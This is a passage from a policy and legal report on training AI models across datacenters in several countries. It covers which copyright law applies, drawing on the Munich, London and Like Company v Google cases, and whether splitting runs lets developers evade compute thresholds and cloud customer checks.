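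This reasoning let a German court rule on copyright claims against OpenAI without first deciding where the company had trained its models. If the parameters contain a song, every server that stores the model also stores the song, so the copying continues after training. Repeating the lyrics to a chatbot user in Germany is a separate use of them.

A copyright claim about the stored copy would seem to require a server in Germany, because a model stored only in Virginia is, strictly, a copy in Virginia. A claim about the model's answers is easier to connect to Germany, because German users receive them.

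The Munich and London rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, because the Munich case concerned lyrics that a language model could reproduce, while the London case concerned an image model that the judge found did not store the works in question. But the rulings leave developers with very different risks. A model trained lawfully abroad could infringe copyright in Germany if it has memorised a protected text. In England, unless Getty's appeal succeeds, a claimant must show that the model itself is a copy.

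The Munich judgment was not final when the court delivered it. OpenAI, which said it disagreed with the ruling, could appeal to the city's higher regional court.

### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice could give a more general answer, but it may decline to. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google Ireland over the Gemini chatbot. Bonadio (2026) recounts in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that the dispute grew out of a 2023 article about a singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers.

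A Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two of them about training. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged caution because the facts were unclear.

At the hearing on 10 March 2026, the judges asked whether Google's training abroad escaped EU copyright rules, according to *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026). *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes an exchange on this point between Google and Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules.

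The exchange concerned Rome II, the EU regulation that determines which country's law applies to many claims for damage. For copyright claims, that is the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. Google accepted that Hungarian law applied, but argued that it could not cover training in another country. A court would have to examine each act separately, so Hungarian law might cover an answer that the chatbot gave in Hungary but not the training behind it.

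Szpunar suggested that the Court might instead have to consider the whole chain of events leading to an infringement. He cited *Acacia*, a case about design rights. Google objected that copyright consists of several rights, such as reproduction and communication to the public, and that each needs its own analysis.

Guadamuz sides with Google. He compares training to reading a copy of a book in one country and then reciting or summarising it in another. The recital might infringe copyright, but it is a different act from making the copy. He also points out that many chatbot answers draw on a live web search, so they may have nothing to do with the training data. His argument is persuasive for those answers but weaker for lyrics that a model can recite without searching, because he assumes that a model contains no copies, which the Munich court disputed.

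The comparison with *Acacia* is also doubtful because that case concerned an EU-wide design right, for which Rome II has a separate rule. Copyright is still a set of national rights, even though EU directives have made them similar.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court to reject both training questions as hypothetical (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training the kind of "online use" that the EU's special right for press publishers covers. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

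Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He treats the chatbot's answers as the relevant part of the case. He thinks EU law can regulate them without breaching the principle of territoriality, and that they may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances.

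The opinion does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow the opinion on admissibility, they will leave the question of training abroad unanswered.

Most of the available scholarship treats the location of training as legally important. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, told MLex in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) that recital 106 of the EU AI Act causes confusion on this point, and the article explains that training abroad falls under the copyright law of the country where it happens. This orthodox view assumes that training happens in one country.

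### One run in three countries

Suppose a Californian company trains a language model with data parallelism at three sites of equal size, in Virginia, England and Germany. A German publisher believes the company used one of its articles. None of the three cases involved a training run like this, so how they would apply can only be inferred.

Each site copies the works it stores or processes. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve acts of reproduction, and Szpunar takes the same view. But some sites may not copy every work, because in data parallelism the replicas process different text. If a work occurs only once in the training data and training uses the data only once, only one site processes it.

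Popular texts occur many times. If the software assigns each occurrence to one of the three sites at random, the chance that the German site processes at least one of *n* occurrences is

1 − (2/3)^*n*

| Occurrences in the training data | Chance that the German site processes the article | Chance that all three sites do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 87% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |

These figures apply only if each site receives just the text it needs. If the company stores the whole dataset at every site, all three hold a copy from the start.

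After each all-reduce, every site has the same model parameters, which reflect the training data from all the sites. If the model memorised the article, then under the Munich court's reasoning all three sites would hold a copy of it, even a site that never received the text. Under the English judge's findings about Stable Diffusion, a model that does not store the works would not be a copy anywhere.

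The answer could change again if the model's layers are split between the sites (pipeline parallelism). The first site receives the text, and the last needs the words the model is trained to predict, but a site in the middle receives only intermediate results. If recovering the article requires all the layers, it is hard to say which site has a copy.

### Which law, and which court

Under the ordinary approach, a court would apply German copyright law to the copies in Germany, UK law to those in England and US law to those in Virginia. The three laws treat commercial training differently. German law has the EU's text and data mining exception, which does not apply if the rights holder has validly opted out. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research. In the United States, the company could argue fair use. Two federal judges accepted that defence for training on books in June 2025,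 on the facts before them.

The company could therefore act lawfully at one site and unlawfully at another in the same training step. The all-reduce would then combine the results from both sites into one model. A court could award damages for the unlawful copies, but the judgments so far do not settle whether it could also order the company to withdraw a model trained partly on those copies.

If courts took the broader approach that Szpunar raised at the hearing, they might instead look for one central place. In *Nintendo v BigBen* (2017), another case about EU-wide designs, the Court of Justice focused on where a company first set an infringement in motion, rather than on each later act. For a split run, that might be the office from which engineers launched the job. Applying one law would be simpler than applying three, but a developer could then choose that law by choosing where its engineers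 work.

Which court can hear the case is a separate question. The publisher could generally sue the company in the United States, where the company is based, though an American court might decline to decide claims under German or UK law. The publisher could also sue in Germany or England over copying in that country. If an Irish subsidiary had taken part in the training, the publisher could sue the subsidiary in Ireland for all the copying it was responsible for, and the Irish court would have to apply the law of each country concerned.

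The developer is a more obvious defendant for the publisher to sue than the owner of a rented datacenter. The developer chooses the data and controls the software, while the owner may not know what its customer is copying.

For chatbot answers, the publisher may not need to rely on any of the sites. Lawyers disagree about whether a country's copyright law applies to any service that people there can use, or only to services that target that country. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that Szpunar leaned towards the first view in an earlier case about streaming television, although the Court never decided the case.

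### What a claimant would have to prove

Getty's experience shows how hard it can be to prove where training took place, even with a London defendant and a single cloud region on the model card. With three sites, a publisher that relies on copying in Germany would need evidence on several points:

- the company used the article at all
- it stored or processed the article in Germany
- the defendant controlled that part of the work
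- for a claim about the model itself, the model contains the article and somebody stored it in Germany

The Like Company case had difficulty on the first point. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. This may help, but a list of sources does not show which site processed them.

The company's own records would be much better evidence. Cloud bills show which regions it used, storage logs show where it kept the files, and the training software may record which replica received each batch. Some developers already keep detailed logs for technical reasons. Google, for example, logged updates in Decoupled DiLoCo, though that log alone would not identify a particular article.

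Google has not disclosed the countries in which it trained Gemini, so a claimant would probably have to use court procedures to get these records. English courts can order extensive disclosure, and US courts can order companies in the US to provide documents for a foreign lawsuit. German procedure offers less access, but a defendant that alone knows the relevant facts sometimes has to give a detailed answer instead of a bare denial.

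If the model could recite the publisher's article, the publisher could demonstrate the copying with a few prompts from an office in Germany, as GEMA did, without having to find out which chips had processed the text.

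## Whether splitting a run defeats compute thresholds

In the autumn of 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training across several datacenters could undermine compute thresholds. The article appeared shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It came out before NVIDIA published its test between Chicago and Ashburn, and well over a year before Google's four-region run.

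### Ball's argument and how it has aged

Ball already doubted thresholds for reasons unrelated to the distance between datacenters. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Raising the threshold risks missing capable models, because developers also learn to train them with less computing. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047. The laws that California and New York later passed count the computing used for the reinforcement learning behind such models, but not the computing a model uses while answering.

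The argument about datacenters was mostly about customer checks. SB 1047 would have required datacenter operators to identify anyone renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and the Commerce Department had proposed similar checks on foreign customers. Ball expected both rules to depend on a compute threshold, so a developer could avoid them by splitting a run across enough datacenters that none reached the threshold.

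This is a real weakness, but it arises mainly when a run is split between cloud companies rather than between one company's datacenters. A cloud company bills each customer for the chips it uses at every site, so it can add up that customer's use. It usually cannot see what the same customer rents from a competitor. The argument also has little force against a duty that falls on the developer. Ball asks, "How many ways are there to slice up 10^26 floating-point operations?" But splitting a run does not change its total compute, which the developer knows.

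Ball was not very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide a run, and was more concerned about "some other actor". The essay also lists technical questions that were then open: whether a run could span datacenters with different owners, how far apart the datacenters could be, and whether they could use different kinds of chip. Later work has answered some of these questions. NVIDIA's sites were 1,000 kilometres apart, one of Google's tests combined two generations of its chips, and independent contributors trained the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B over the internet. But there appears to be no public example of a run above 10^26 operations across unrelated owners.

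Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a similar view to Ball's in March 2025. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), he discussed new DiLoCo results for models of up to 10 billion parameters and wrote that distributed training "breaks some of the assumptions of AI policy".

### Only a few companies have enough chips

That same month, Transformer reported that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, thought the fears were overstated. A divided run needs as much computing as one at a single site. Only around a dozen companies owned datacenters that could supply enough for a leading model, even across several locations. A government could track their chip purchases, and companies that rent out chips know who their biggest customers are. Each site would still be too large to keep secret, and so would the work of laying fibre between them.

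Later evidence has weakened the point about fibre the most. Google trained a model across four regions over existing links, although that model was far smaller than the leading ones.

The point about ownership has held up better. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They note that very fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, making these chips too expensive for most potential competitors.

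However, Heim and Pilz were writing about the most advanced models, which need more computing every year, while a legal threshold can stay at 10^26 operations for years. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site alone could exceed that amount in about a week. More companies can therefore become able to cross the threshold, even if only a dozen can compete at the frontier, and a regulator would have more of them to watch.

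Transformer's headline said decentralised training was not a policy nightmare "yet". The main reason for the "yet" was that reinforcement learning could let developers use smaller sites without building much fibre. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, called this kind of training "something we don't understand as well".

Developers have since spread reinforcement learning in this way. The Beam model's developer, for example, used two companies' clouds. Neither company would necessarily have seen the whole job, even though the developer was not hiding anything and later described the arrangement publicly.

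### Compute structuring

A developer could deliberately split a run to avoid a rule. Researchers call this compute structuring, after a practice in banking. US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began breaking theirs into smaller ones to avoid the report. US law now makes this a crime. Egan and Heim (2023) warned in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that developers might split up their computing in the same way.

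Whether splitting a run counts as structuring depends as much on the company's purpose as on the split itself. A company that trains at two sites because neither alone has enough electricity is not structuring, even if the compute at each site falls below a limit.

Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods make compute structuring "significantly more feasible than before", but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They think cloud companies might detect it by monitoring how much data a customer's chips exchange with the outside world and where that data goes. Detection would be difficult unless the companies shared information. Kryś and colleagues also thought in 2025 that work on customer checks was moving too slowly.

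*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, and suggests that authorities could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade. It also cites a researcher named Mueller, whose position it presents as the strongest sceptical one. Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best in Mueller's view.

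Mueller's objection is strong against any plan to monitor all computing. It is weaker against the EU and state laws, which rely on developers to count their own computing. It matters most for developers that would not report honestly, or at all.

A bank reports its customers' transactions, so a customer who splits them up may prevent any report. EU and state AI laws instead require developers to report on their own models, so splitting a training run can only make a violation harder to discover.

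The history of the banking rule also shows that such rules depend on enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce it for more than a decade, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, as did customers' attempts to avoid it.

### Counting a run, seeing it and getting an answer

The dispute often merges three separate questions:

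- Does the rule count the whole run?
- Can anyone other than the developer see it?
- Can an authority compel an answer?

A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table applies them to the four main sets of rules. "Outsider" here means a company that supplies chips to the developer.

| Rule | Run divided among | Does the rule count the whole? | Can an outsider see the whole? | Can an authority compel an answer? |
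|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Sites | As a model, yes; as a cluster, no | Yes, if one company supplies every site | Yes, from US companies |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Cloud companies | As a model, yes; as a cluster, no | No | Yes, from US companies |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Countries | As a model, yes, for a US developer | Only if one company supplies every site | From US companies, but hardly from foreign ones |
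| EU AI Act | Sites | Yes | Yes, if one company supplies every site | Yes, from the developer |
| EU AI Act | Cloud companies | Yes | No | Yes, from the developer |
| EU AI Act | Countries | Yes, if the model reaches the EU market | Only if one company supplies every site | Yes, from a developer that wants to sell in the EU |
| California and New York laws | Sites | Yes | Yes, if one company supplies every site | Yes, from the developer |
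| California and New York laws | Cloud companies | Yes | No | Yes, from the developer |
| California and New York laws | Countries | Yes, but New York requires a link to the state | Only if one company supplies every site | Only if the developer has enough ties to the state |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Sites | Yes, if they are linked | Yes, if one company supplies every site | Yes, from the datacenters' owner or operator |
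| US export rule of November 2026 | Cloud companies | Unclear | No | From each company, about its own customers |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Countries | Probably, if the sites are linked, but apparently not chips inside the US | Only if one company supplies every site | Mainly by threatening the supply of chips |

The export rule counts the computing power available to Chinese companies rather than the operations in a training run, so its entries need a qualification.

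Splitting a run defeats a compute threshold only where the rule counts compute separately for each site or supplier. Every rule based on a model's total compute includes all the shares. How much outsiders can see depends on how many companies supply the chips, and hardly on the law.

The power to demand information is also of little use if nobody can check the answers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that Biden's order required developers to report large training runs but included no way to verify the reports. They thought the Defense Production Act let the government demand information for an assessment but did not create a lasting system for sharing and checking it. The European Commission has stronger powers but much the same difficulty verifying what developers tell it.

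A fully decentralised run, with nobody in charge, would be the hardest case. Volunteers have not yet pooled enough computing to make this urgent for the highest thresholds. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first computing pool to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take more than three years. This is a rough guide because training a model makes very different demands on the machines.

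### What one cloud company can see

Cloud companies already record a lot about their customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed several companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers. A company knows which chips a customer rented and for how long because it needs this information for billing, and customers would find it hard to falsify. It usually also measures electricity use and network traffic, but it normally cannot inspect the customer's code, data or model.

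The bill is enough to estimate roughly how much computing the customer did, using the same hardware formula that the European Commission lets developers use. This estimate is an upper limit for any one training run on those chips, because the customer may have used some of them for something else.

It gives no limit for the run as a whole. In the earlier example, a model is trained at three sites that each perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If three unrelated cloud companies own the sites, each company's records show 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The records would look the same if the customer had trained a smaller model at that site alone, so a company can't tell from its own records which happened. Only the developer knows that the total is 1.2 × 10^25.

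A cloud company may not be sure whether a customer is training a model. In one study of more than 3,000 jobs, software used data about how the chips behaved to distinguish between types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to commercial datacenters, where hardware and software vary more. An error rate of 5 per cent might also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

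Egan and Heim thought the problem would be manageable because they expected most customers to use far less compute than a high threshold and a handful to use far more, under contracts so large that sales staff would negotiate them individually. They suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

Heim and colleagues estimate that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent of their top speed. That looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough using the European Commission's figure for the chip's speed. A customer ordering either number would be very conspicuous, but less so if it divided the run among several cloud companies, because each would see a smaller order.

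### Pooling the records

As a remedy, Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information so they can recognise a customer who buys computing from several of them. Heim and colleagues support the idea, and Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a government programme could organise it. None of the four sets of rules in the table appears to require such a scheme.

US antitrust law is an obstacle because it can limit the business information that competitors exchange. Egan and Heim think a carefully designed scheme could comply. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that companies may properly share information about cybersecurity threats. The agencies could publish similar guidance for computing, or Congress could protect the sharing by law.

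The companies could use a technique called private set intersection to find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. If one company serves customers A, B and C, and another serves C, D and E, both learn only that they share C. They could then compare how much computing C uses.

Even shared records would not prove that C had crossed a threshold. If each company had sold C enough chip time for 6 × 10^25 operations, the combined 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the US state threshold, but C might have used one half to train a model and the other to run a chatbot. The records would give an authority good reason to question C, but the authority would still need the power to make C answer.

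Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Security features built into chips might eventually let customers prove facts about a training run without revealing their code or data, but developers have yet to show that these features work reliably in commercial use.

Pooling would be harder across borders. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and a foreign government might not want its companies to report customers to the US government. Both papers suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

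It would also do little about developers that own their datacenters, such as Google and Meta, because no independent company keeps the records. Heim and colleagues have similar doubts about close partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, since both partners gain from fast progress and might be tempted to agree on a false report. They recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for such cases.

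The export rule could give datacenter owners conflicting incentives about sharing customer information. An owner's duty to get a licence depends on what it knows, so learning that a customer's Chinese parent also rents chips at a linked site could create a new duty. But BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, so a datacenter owner cannot simply choose not to find out.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that distributed training could let determined developers escape rules that rely on finding large clusters, unless governments add countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing. Seferis and Fist (2025), however, conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is likely feasible* that detecting such evasion is probably feasible and practical.

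### Who would want to hide a run

None of the known split runs appears to have been an attempt to avoid a threshold. Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted more power, space or chips than one building or campus could provide, and they have publicized the results in technical papers and press releases. Splitting a run also takes money and effort, and for a large company, publishing a safety framework under California's law is probably much cheaper than building a second campus.

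A company that sells a model has trouble hiding a large training run, even one split across datacenters. Customers and regulators know who made the model and can test how capable it is. Outsiders can also estimate how much compute it took to train, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4. If the model matched the best in the world and the company said it had used less than 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission would have an obvious reason to ask for its records. The model's performance would not establish the exact total, and the company might be telling the truth if it were unusually efficient.

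This reasoning does not cover a model that nobody outside the organisation sees. A government programme, a criminal group, or a company that uses its best model only for its own research has no product that would reveal it. Heim and colleagues expect the temptation to hide to grow as models become more profitable and more useful to criminals.

Stricter rules would also increase the incentive to avoid them. A developer has much more to gain from avoiding a law that can block a model's release, as the main bills before Congress would allow, than from avoiding one that mostly requires documents. Ball warned of something like this in 2024, when he compared attempts to control AI development to the "War on Drugs" and predicted that they would drive much of that development "into the dark".

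Among the rules now in force, the export rule creates the strongest incentive to split a run, because a Chinese developer can lose its overseas chips under it, while a Californian developer above the threshold mostly has to write reports. The export rule is also the least clear about runs divided among unrelated cloud companies.
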